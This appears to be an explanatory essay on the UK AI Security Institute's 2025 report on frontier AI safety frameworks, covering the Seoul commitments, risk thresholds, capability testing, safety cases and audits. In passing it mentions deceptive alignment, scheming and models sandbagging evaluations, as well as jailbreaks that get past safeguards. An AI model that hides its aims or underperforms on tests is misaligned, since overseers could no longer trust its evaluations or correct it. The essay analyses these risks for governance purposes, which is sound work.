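# The UK AI Security Institute's "Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" and the Seoul commitments

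## What AI companies promised in Seoul, and how the report came about

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* is a 38-page report on how an AI company can write a good safety framework, a published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its most capable models. Marie Davidsen Buhl, Ben Bucknall and Tammy Masterson wrote it for the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, and dated it 5 February 2025. Nine days later the institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies had promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

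Safety frameworks have since become a prominent way for companies to manage AI risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A guide to writing them is still useful because they still differ on basic points: how a company defines its levels of risk, how often it tests, how much margin it leaves between a test result and a danger level, and whether its last resort is to pause development or to delete the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

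### The first frameworks and the list of nine processes

ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, developed the idea in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to deploy or scale up further until those protections improve. METR thought good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe if widely adopted, but it expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

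Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the approach. Its AI Safety Levels loosely followed the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Level 2 covered models like Anthropic's own at the time, which might give instructions for a bioweapon, but only ones that were unreliable or that a search engine could also provide. Level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic left level 4 to be defined later. Each level brought stricter requirements, and the company had to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to meet them.

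Level 3 is an early example of a capability threshold, a danger level defined by what a model can do. Companies judge whether a model has reached it largely through model evaluations, tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. They respond with mitigations, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse, and protecting the weights from theft. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with its Preparedness Framework.

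The UK government took up the same approach before the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Six companies published their safety policies on 27 October at the Technology Secretary's request, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's table of policies also includes a seventh company, Inflection. On 27 October the government also published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists nine things a company's policy might cover.

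The first process on the list was responsible capability scaling, in which companies assess risks, set thresholds, attach mitigations to each threshold, and prepare to pause if the mitigations are not ready. Six more processes covered areas where many companies had already made pledges in July 2023: model evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), information sharing, security, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated material, and research on AI's risks. The government added misuse monitoring and controls on training data.

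It presented all this as a "potential menu" with no force as policy. Some of the details were still more demanding than anything the companies later signed. Thresholds were to be based on observations specific enough that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Companies might set lower "buffer" thresholds so that they could act before a model reached the dangerous level. They would tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before deploying it. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, called the list the most comprehensive and detailed to date.

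In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who favours an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, found most of the requests fine but none of the companies' answers close to adequate. The main thing he found missing was independent risk assessment by a panel of actuaries, who would estimate the danger each company posed. This would go well beyond the outside testing on the government's list. Matthew Gray, who read the answers more closely for the same piece, found little to evaluate in a written policy unless the company gave a plainly bad answer.

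### The text of the commitments

On 21 May 2024, AI companies committed to parts of this menu. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set three outcomes. Companies are to identify, assess and manage risks effectively (paragraphs I to V), be accountable for developing and deploying their models safely (VI), and be appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

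| Paragraph | What a company undertakes | Room left by the wording |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment, taking account of its capabilities, its context and how well mitigations work | Assessment before and during training, and use of outside evaluations, "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds with input from trusted actors, monitor how close a model is to them, explain the choice and give examples of intolerable risk | Home government's input "as appropriate" |
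| III | Explain how it will choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased weights | No minimum standard |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and proceed only if the remaining risk would stay below it | The company makes that assessment |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do I to IV, and contribute to and heed emerging best practice, standards and science | No amount |
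| VI | Adhere to I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources | No test of "sufficient" |
| VII | Give the public an account of how it implements I to VI, and share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government | Exceptions for added risk and sensitive commercial information; private sharing "as appropriate" |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in judging its risks, its framework and its adherence | "if at all" |

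A "home government" is the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This threshold rises as the best models improve, so a signatory that falls behind may have no model to which the duties apply, although it has still promised a framework.

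Paragraph II, the most important, commits companies to setting thresholds, which are levels, fixed in advance, at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Companies may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has breached it. Suppose a company sets its threshold at the point where a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and tests show that a new model can do so. The company applies its mitigations and then judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains. If it judges that risk low enough, it may go ahead. If no mitigation would reduce the risk enough, it has promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all.

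The commitments' wording fits capability thresholds awkwardly. Safeguards can reduce the danger from a model capable of explaining how to make a pathogen, but they don't remove that capability. A capability threshold therefore has to work as a trigger for safeguards, and the company needs a further standard for deciding whether those safeguards are enough, which the commitments don't provide.

The promise to stop is the strongest in the document, but it depends on the company's own judgement. The company picks the threshold, runs the tests and assesses the remaining risk, and the text does not define "severe". The preamble allows a company to change its approach if it explains the change publicly. On a plain reading, a company could raise a threshold just as its models approached it, give its reasons, and still comply with the wording of the pledge.

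Paragraph VII lets a company withhold sensitive commercial information only where the harm of disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society, though the company itself makes that judgment. It should still give trusted actors more detail than it gives the public. Paragraph VIII is weaker than the 2023 list, which had suggested independent audits, because a company that gives outsiders no role in its framework can comply by saying so.

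### Who signed, and how people reacted

The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, gives the official list of sixteen companies. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government's page for the commitments shows an addition on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new companies as Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to twenty. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published frameworks from at least twelve of them.

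The companies agreed to "voluntary commitments" that name no inspector and carry no penalty, so nothing enforces them. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the undertaking to halt dangerous models but said that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the signatory xAI, likewise hoped the commitments would lay a foundation for domestic regulation. Both comments appeared among many endorsements in the government's own press release, so they reflect relatively favourable opinion.

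There was already some reason to doubt voluntary pledges. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of the four major developers who had agreed at Bletchley to pre-deployment testing had not yet given AISI access. When asked whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, and when mandatory ones would come, the technology ministry said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

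The text also does not mention scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims of its own), alignment (making a model's aims match its developer's intentions), or control (methods for keeping a model safe even if alignment has failed). It contains nothing specific about companies using their own models internally before customers have access, for instance to speed up AI research. The UK government had warned in its 2023 list that a high-risk system could cause harm "during internal deployment". A company could satisfy all eight paragraphs with a framework that covered only misuse by outsiders.

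### The research behind the report

The signatories had less than nine months to write a kind of document with few precedents. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, noted that only a handful of firms had published one and that few research organisations had written on the subject until recently. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted four by September 2024: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's (May 2024) and Magic's (July 2024), which was published before Magic signed the commitments.

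Alaga and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wanted to make such documents comparable, which was much the problem Gray had met a year earlier. Their rubric has seven criteria in three groups that roughly match the Seoul outcomes:

- Effectiveness: credibility (would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it?) and robustness (does it allow for error, with safety margins, overlapping methods and regular revision?).
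- Adherence: feasibility (can the company do what it says?), compliance (will it?) and empowerment (do the responsible staff have the resources, and enough independence from, say, the product team?).
- Assurance: transparency and external scrutiny.

Twenty-one indicators specify the criteria in more detail. Graders mark each criterion from A, where any further improvement would be marginal, to F, where almost every part needs work. They could use a survey, a Delphi study (experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again) or an audit with access to confidential material.

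Alaga and colleagues distinguished credibility from best practice. They suggested that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until somebody can formally verify its safety. If so, a company could adopt every existing practice and still deserve a poor grade, which limits what any survey of current practice can establish. They also acknowledged that much of their rubric rests on judgement and that it weights all seven criteria equally, although the criteria are unlikely to matter equally. It also includes no sample commitments, so a company could learn from it how outsiders might grade a framework and still not know what to write.

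AISI and GovAI raised that problem with the companies at an invitation-only conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* had announced the conference in September as a chance for signatories to compare plans before the Paris summit. According to a freedom-of-information *Response* of September 2024, the conference was mainly for staff working on the commitments at the signatory companies, and secondarily for specialist researchers. A second *Response*, of October 2024, gave a capacity limit of 90 and listed the research organisations, which included METR, RAND, Apollo Research, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

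AISI's call for submissions, published in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, tied most of its topics to numbered commitments. AISI asked how evaluations might fail to identify risks, whether thresholds should depend on capabilities alone and who should set them, which models warrant what level of security and at what cost, and what information companies should share with the public, with selected groups, or only with governments. Five of the twelve topics concerned the first outcome, on managing risk, and only one concerned internal governance. AISI issued the call in September, about four months after sixteen companies had promised to set thresholds, and was still asking how to check that a threshold was adequate.

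Few people were working on these questions. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists as GovAI research a paper on safety cases that Buhl wrote with two of the rubric's three authors, and a paper on technical AI governance that Bucknall co-wrote. GovAI also says that leading companies' voluntary frameworks drew on its research. The "current thinking" that the AISI report set out to summarise therefore came partly from its authors' own colleagues. This is hard to avoid in so new a field, but it is relevant where the report describes a practice as gaining recognition.

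Buhl and colleagues say they drew on companies, governments and researchers. Their paper offers guidance, divided into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance, but does not grade the companies. They call the practices "emerging", meaning that they are promising and gaining recognition among experts but not yet settled. They hope the paper will serve as an overview of work to date and a starting point for further discussion.

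AISI issued a companion paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues explain in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that a framework states a company's general policy, and a safety case can test one system against it. They imagine companies one day publishing safety cases much as they now publish model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. They concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

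The report is dated five days before the Paris summit opened. That was probably too late to change many first drafts, so the advice was likely most useful to companies that had missed the deadline or were about to revise their frameworks.

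## What the report advises on risks, thresholds and safeguards

Buhl and colleagues make risk identification and assessment the first core area of a framework, and risk mitigation the second. They connect the two in AISI's blog post on the subject, writing that a framework typically sets conditions for developing and deploying a model safely, and that these conditions depend on what the model can do and which safety measures are in place.

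The Frontier Model Forum lists the report alongside two other guides to what goes into a framework. One is the Forum's own brief on components, and the other is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the twelve policies METR had counted by March 2025. Both guides divide the process into steps. A company chooses which risks to cover, sets thresholds, tests its models, applies mitigations, judges how much risk remains, and goes ahead, restricts the model or stops.

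### Choosing the risks

The Frontier Model Forum's components brief asked companies to cover risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and from cyber attacks. The Forum saw no broad consensus on other risks. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) added advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend or automating AI research.

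The Forum also explained what qualifies a risk for inclusion. The model must add to the danger compared with existing tools such as search engines, and there must be a credible route to harm that is severe, large in scale, and either fast or irreversible. For severity, the Forum suggested harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It also pointed to the UK's National Risk Register, which counts more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic. Even a rough figure helps, because the Seoul commitments give none. The requirement that harm be fast or irreversible is more debatable, because it gives priority to sudden disasters over harms that build up slowly.

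Next the company describes how the harm would come about, which the Forum calls threat modelling. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and work back to what a model would have to contribute. They can also start from something a model can do and ask who might misuse it. The Forum recommends doing both. The result should name an attacker, the tasks the attacker can't manage alone, and the abilities that would fill the gap, because the company will later test for those abilities.

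Biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research were the most common dangers in the policies METR compared. Only Google DeepMind's policy listed deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. Cohere's policy focused on its business customers and covered malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Several developers added sections on manipulation or misalignment later in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

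AISI and the OECD brought developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the Paris summit. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants warned against groupthink about the usual three domains, and against applying one standard to all of them when the evidence differs so much. There is a long record of cybercrime but hardly any of a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes.

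### Setting the thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* compares the main ways of drawing the line:

| Type of threshold | What it measures | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power used to train the model | Easy to understand and measure | Misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones |
| Capability | What the model could do without mitigations | Developers can test for it, and it is closer to the harm than compute | Leaves out how people will use the model once it is deployed |
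| Risk | Estimated likelihood and size of the harm | The most direct link to effects on society | Reliable estimates are very hard to produce |

The Forum would use compute only as a first filter. It considers capability thresholds a workable compromise for now, and METR found them in nine of the twelve policies. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent and asks whether its model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to one of them. This keeps attention on the harm, but it works only if the company has thought of the right scenarios.

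Other industries use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Regulators can hold aircraft makers to this figure because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. AI companies lack both the data and that understanding, and their models have many uses. Some participants at the OECD workshop still did not accept novelty as an excuse for lacking thresholds, since people began discussing thresholds for nuclear power when that industry was also new. Participants also pointed out that every threshold contains a judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that a precise-looking probability can hide this judgement.

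Capability thresholds can also be imprecise. In the policies that METR compares, OpenAI's "high" level for CBRN is "meaningfully improved assistance" to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is significant help to people with basic science backgrounds, tested by comparing what they could achieve with the model and with 2023's online resources, given funding and up to a year. Amazon asks whether a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, which seems a higher bar. xAI's draft used scores on public tests, with example thresholds such as 15% on a virology test where expert virologists average 22.1%. A score is easy to check, but it is much less clear what 15% implies about anyone's ability to make a weapon.

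The commitments don't set a standard for judging whether safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum outlines one with two thresholds, applied in sequence. The first, an enabling capability threshold, triggers closer assessment and stronger safeguards. The second, an acceptable development or deployment threshold, applies to the model with its safeguards on, and the company goes ahead only if the model meets it. The companies word this second threshold loosely. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

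### Testing, with a margin and a schedule

A test is useful only if it shows what the model can do at its full capability. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared included an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities, and nine set out when or how often to test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing before and during training and before deployment, with repeat tests at each two-, four- or sixfold increase in relevant capabilities.

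Tests scheduled by time or by increases in compute can miss some new abilities. AISI noted that outsiders may draw new abilities out of an existing model, for instance with new software for running models as agents or a new way around safeguards. A developer might therefore need to test a model again even if it hasn't changed the model.

Test results also tend to understate a model's capabilities. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Small changes in prompts can also shift the scores. A company can allow for this by acting before the measured result reaches the threshold. Google does so with predefined alert thresholds in its early-warning evaluations, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment*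 (2025) describes as a way to keep a safety buffer before deployment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin that also covers later improvements in the model and the failure of safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often omit the margin.

### Applying safeguards and judging what remains

METR found that eleven of the twelve policies include measures to secure a model's weights, and eleven include deployment measures, which stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. The Frontier Model Forum wants a framework to describe the measures for each threshold, as far as possible without making them easier to defeat, and how the company will keep checking that they work.

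Some measures deserve more trust than others. Safety engineers prefer a design that is safe in itself to a guard added afterwards, and a guard to a warning label, because guards fail and people ignore labels. For AI, the closest equivalent to a safe design is keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Ziosi and colleagues report evidence that this can robustly prevent a model from learning a complex scientific subject, though it works less well on simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Unlearning and refusal training are both guards. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, suppresses dangerous abilities in most situations, but attackers can often restore them with prompts or further training. Many of these measures have little record of use, so a company can't be very sure how often they fail.

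The company then has to compare the remaining risk with a baseline. A fixed baseline is the world as it stood at a set date, say 2023. A marginal baseline is what people can already do today, including with rival models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards, while a marginal one permits "risk creep". If each of ten releases raises a risk by 5% over the one before, each increase looks tolerable, but together they raise the risk by 63%.

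Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all left themselves some room to relax their safeguards if competitors went without comparable ones. OpenAI committed to confirming that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announcing the change, and staying more protective than the competitor. Anthropic promised to stay more conservative than the other developer and to press for regulation. These conditions matter, but a company that can relax its safeguards because of what competitors do has made a weaker commitment than its threshold alone suggests.

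Finally, the company decides whether to deploy the model or develop it further. OpenAI's first framework had an unusually clear rule: it could deploy a model only if the risk after mitigation was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. In its components brief, the Frontier Model Forum said that all existing frameworks, of which there were then only a handful, included a commitment to restrict development and deployment when safeguards fall short. By March 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of the twelve policies and for halting development in seven. Cohere's and Nvidia's policies and xAI's draft had neither, although such conditions were the central promise of the Seoul commitments.

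### A worked example

Suppose a company worries that people with basic scientific training could use its next model to plan how to produce a known pathogen. The numbers that follow are invented.

The company gives volunteers a written planning exercise and has experts judge their answers. 10% of volunteers produce a workable plan using only the online resources of 2023. The company sets its capability threshold at 40% and an alert at 25%. It will test each time the model's general capability doubles, and again before release.

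Halfway through training, volunteers using the model reach 18%, and training continues. At the end they reach 29%, using a version without refusal training so that the result reflects what the model can do. That is past the alert, so the company tests again with better tools and more time, and gets 34%. Because a real attacker could spend a year on the task, the company thinks its test may understate the score by up to 8 points. It adds those points to get 42% and treats the model as having crossed the threshold.

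The company now trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and account monitoring, and tightens the security of the weights. Its second standard is that no more than 15% of volunteers may succeed with the safeguards on, even when skilled testers help them get around the safeguards. In the test 12% succeed, so the company offers the model through its own servers. It can't publish the weights on the same evidence, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the refusals and bring the success rate back to about 42%.

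A month later somebody posts a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, and the figure rises to 30%. The company limits biology questions to vetted users while it works on a fix. If no fix brought the figure below 15%, the company would have to withdraw the model permanently from everyone except the vetted users. If it could not protect the weights of a more capable successor, it would have to stop training that model.

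A threshold based on estimated risk could have given a different answer at launch. Say the company tolerates one additional mass-casualty attack in 10,000 years. It guesses that two groups a year attempt one, that half of them would use this model, and that one workable plan in a hundred leads to an attack. The safeguarded model raises the success rate by 2 points, from 10% to 12%:

2 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 attacks a year, or one in 5,000 years.

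The model fails. But if one plan in 500 leads to an attack, the answer becomes one in 25,000 years and the model passes. Nobody has measured what share of plans lead to an attack. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows how much the safeguards reduce the added risk. They cut it from 32 points to 2, a factor of 16, whatever the right guess about attackers.

### Testing one system with a safety case

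The company in the example still needs to show that its results, taken together, justify the conclusion "safe enough". AISI proposes doing this with a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues divide into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two.

Here the main claim, taken directly from the company's framework, might be that the model keeps novices below 15% when offered through the company's servers with its safeguards on. That claim would rest on narrower ones: that the volunteers resemble likely attackers, that the testers tried hard enough to defeat the safeguards, and that nobody can steal the weights. Listing these shows where the case is weak, because the 12% result supports the second only a little and the third not at all.

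In AISI's scheme, the writer of a safety case sends it to a red team, which either rejects it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. AISI expects companies to use safety cases mainly for internal decisions at first. In one of its examples, engineers consult an unfinished case when deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about robbing a bank. In another, a response team checks whether the original case accounted for a jailbreak that has appeared on social media.

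The open problems AISI lists include how to word a safety case's main claim, which notation to use, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far arguments and evaluations generalise. Open questions about testing include how far to rely on capability evaluations, whether testers bring out a model's full ability, and whether future models might "sandbag" (deliberately underperform). AISI hopes to make progress by writing sketches for particular systems and templates that others can fill in. Developers can already write rudimentary safety cases from existing frameworks, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), but safety cases for future systems will probably need significant research breakthroughs.

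Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI at all. Engineers designed them for mature systems, and they are less useful when the dangers are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a danger nobody has thought of, so a well-organised document might create false confidence. That seems a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof, but a less persuasive reason not to write one, since a company without one relies on the same assumptions without writing them down.

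### Too vague, too narrow and too hard to check

Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research collected the complaints about the first frameworks a month before AISI's report. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) wrote that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" means, and that Anthropic had not yet defined its highest thresholds. The frameworks covered too few kinds and levels of risk, and left out how a disaster could happen and how likely it was. Outsiders could not check whether companies complied with such loose wording, or compare companies that used different thresholds.

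Pistillo first proposes replacing broad thresholds with "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can perform a dangerous task. Standards bodies would agree on a common list. A company could then test for each skill and get an earlier warning, and outsiders would know what it had tested. Pistillo also proposes writing safety cases into the framework, with a promise not to scale up or deploy further until a case shows the system is safe.

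Pistillo acknowledges that experts may not agree on the precursors, that new abilities may appear faster than anyone can list them, and that an international standard usually takes about three years. He proposes starting with whatever the companies can agree on through the Frontier Model Forum and letting standards bodies build on it. He also cites an estimate that companies have less than a 20% chance of producing high-assurance safety cases and would be unlikely to pause without them. He would therefore phase in the promise to stop, but keep the rest because even imperfect safety cases make decisions easier to examine.

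A common list would help with comparison, but probably less with vagueness, because some of the missing detail is private and some of it nobody has worked out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN. It also kept a list of specific capabilities of concern, which it shared only with selected organisations such as AISI.

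### Departures from established risk management

Ziosi and colleagues, a group of 29 led from Oxford, argue that emerging AI practices can depart from established risk management or even undermine it, so a company might follow them all and still manage risk badly. Safety engineers normally define risk by the severity and likelihood of harm, then compare it with the level they have decided is acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, which makes it hard to say how strong a safeguard needs to be. They also measure against different and shifting baselines, and judge each risk separately, with little guidance on whether several tolerable risks add up to an intolerable one.

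Other papers from around the time of AISI's report made parts of this case. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) criticises companies for lacking the rigour of other high-risk industries and proposes quantitative metrics with clearly defined thresholds. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) calls for estimates of the chance that a company fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, fails to detect it, or can't mitigate it. In the worked example, the company's 8-point margin crudely accounts for the chance of failing to detect a capability, but the company doesn't account for the chance of failing to anticipate one.

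The Frontier Model Forum reasonably replies that aviation's methods deal mainly with accidents, and that engineers can count how often parts fail. Much of the danger that AI frameworks address comes from people who adapt to safeguards and use a general-purpose product whose future abilities are unknown. Risk estimates in this field often come from expert opinion, so a company that had to state a probability might choose one that let it proceed.

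Still, this is an argument against relying on the numbers alone, which few of the critics ask for. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can give a false sense of precision. Ben Bucknall, who co-wrote AISI's report, also worked on *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares the two traditions. Researchers have begun to break attack scenarios into steps, estimate how much a model helps at each, and combine the estimates, much as in the example above. They have done this for nine kinds of cyber risk, where they can learn from past attacks, but there is no comparable history for loss of control over an AI system.

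## What the report advises on governance, accountability and transparency

Buhl and colleagues make governance the third core area of a safety framework. They don't single out any mechanism in their abstract, and the more detailed proposals come from the companies' own frameworks and from other researchers. In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues, including Bucknall, published the memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, which compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000 and its application to AI, ISO/IEC 23894. They cite the AISI report for the elements that frameworks share, including governance and transparency. METR (2025) also counts accountability and rules for updates as common elements.

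Governance matters because even a precise framework leaves a lot to judgement. In the worked example, the company measured 34% and added 8 points for what its test might have missed, which took the model past the 40% threshold. If it had added 5 points, the model would have stayed below it, and the framework would not have required new safeguards. Somebody has to choose that number, probably while the product team is pressing to launch.

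### Who can stop a release

In paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, companies promise to keep reviewing their internal governance and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The paragraph doesn't require them to give anyone in particular the power to stop a release.

Under the ISO standards, top management is accountable for managing risk, so that the people who set a company's priorities also know its dangers. A separate oversight body is accountable for monitoring how management does this. Companies follow this pattern loosely. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decide together whether certain measures are sufficient, and the officer shares plans with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governing body. OpenAI gives responsibility to a Safety Advisory Group, which a board committee oversees. Google has an AGI Safety Council,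 and Microsoft relies on its executive officers.

A joint decision gives a safety officer a formal veto, but its strength in practice depends on who can replace the officer and whether the board can block a plan or only read it. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies have little guidance on adapting these roles to different kinds of company. Frontier AI is the main product at Anthropic and OpenAI, but one business among many at Google, Microsoft and Meta.

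They also found that most frameworks are ambiguous about resources or don't mention them, although the standards stress them and paragraph VI names them. This gap matters because thorough testing takes resources. The company in the worked example tested its model a second time with better tools and more time, but a team without the staff or computing power would have had to stop at the first score.

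### How anyone checks that a company follows its framework

Paragraph VI also commits companies to adhere to paragraphs I to V, but it includes no way of checking that they do. One way is internal audit, which is standard at listed companies and banks. Internal auditors work for the company, as employees or contractors, but report directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish three levels of audit:

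- Model: do the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do, and do the filters work when people attack them?
- System: would access controls and monitoring catch somebody stealing the weights of an unreleased model?
- Governance: do the safety committees, release approvals and procedures for raising concerns work as the company intended?

Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive, delay releases and go out of date as soon as people find new jailbreaks. Governance audits are cheaper and their results last longer, though they can't show whether a given model is safe. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases, some of them months old. They favour having an in-house chief audit executive bring in outside specialists, because this limits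 how many outsiders see sensitive information while keeping some independence.

In December 2025 they saw little evidence that anyone was checking compliance with safety frameworks. Companies did hold security certificates and hire outsiders such as METR and Apollo Research to test particular capabilities, but these checks largely missed the risks from models used internally before release.

Staff may notice a breach long before an auditor does. Ziosi and colleagues found channels for reporting non-compliance at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and recommend protecting the people who use them and setting out how serious cases reach senior levels. The scope of that protection matters because a policy limited to illegal acts would not protect an engineer who reported that managers had skipped a test required only by a voluntary framework. The company survey in the Future of Life Institute's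 *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) has separate questions on breaches of the law, breaches of the public safety framework, and safety concerns that may break no specific policy.

The company could also have an independent reviewer assess whether it is keeping to its own framework, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews. A compliance review differs from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework itself is good enough. In the worked example, a compliance reviewer could confirm that the company tested on schedule, added its margin and kept novices below 15% with the safeguards on, while an adequacy reviewer would judge whether 15% is tolerable.

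Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a compliance review, each involving one of the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte):

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts in each field |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also operational records and technical systems |
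| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of specific checks | A full list of specific checks |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key parties | A public summary, with private details for key parties |
| If the company falls short | No delay | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
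| Timing | Occasional | Yearly | Yearly |

The combinations of reviewers reflect a shortage of firms with both auditing and frontier AI expertise. The accounting firms know how to check compliance and handle secrets but have little experience of frontier AI, while evaluation firms such as METR have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The minimalist version seems to be of little use as a check, because the public learns only that the review happened and a bad result doesn't delay anything.

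Stronger reviews also carry risks. Reviewers see information that would be valuable to thieves. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who found a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's customer data. Reviewers who hope to keep a large client have a reason to be lenient, and employees may keep quiet for fear of retaliation or legal trouble. Companies can reduce these risks by logging what reviewers read, hiring review firms that sell them no other services, and offering employees credibly anonymous interviews.

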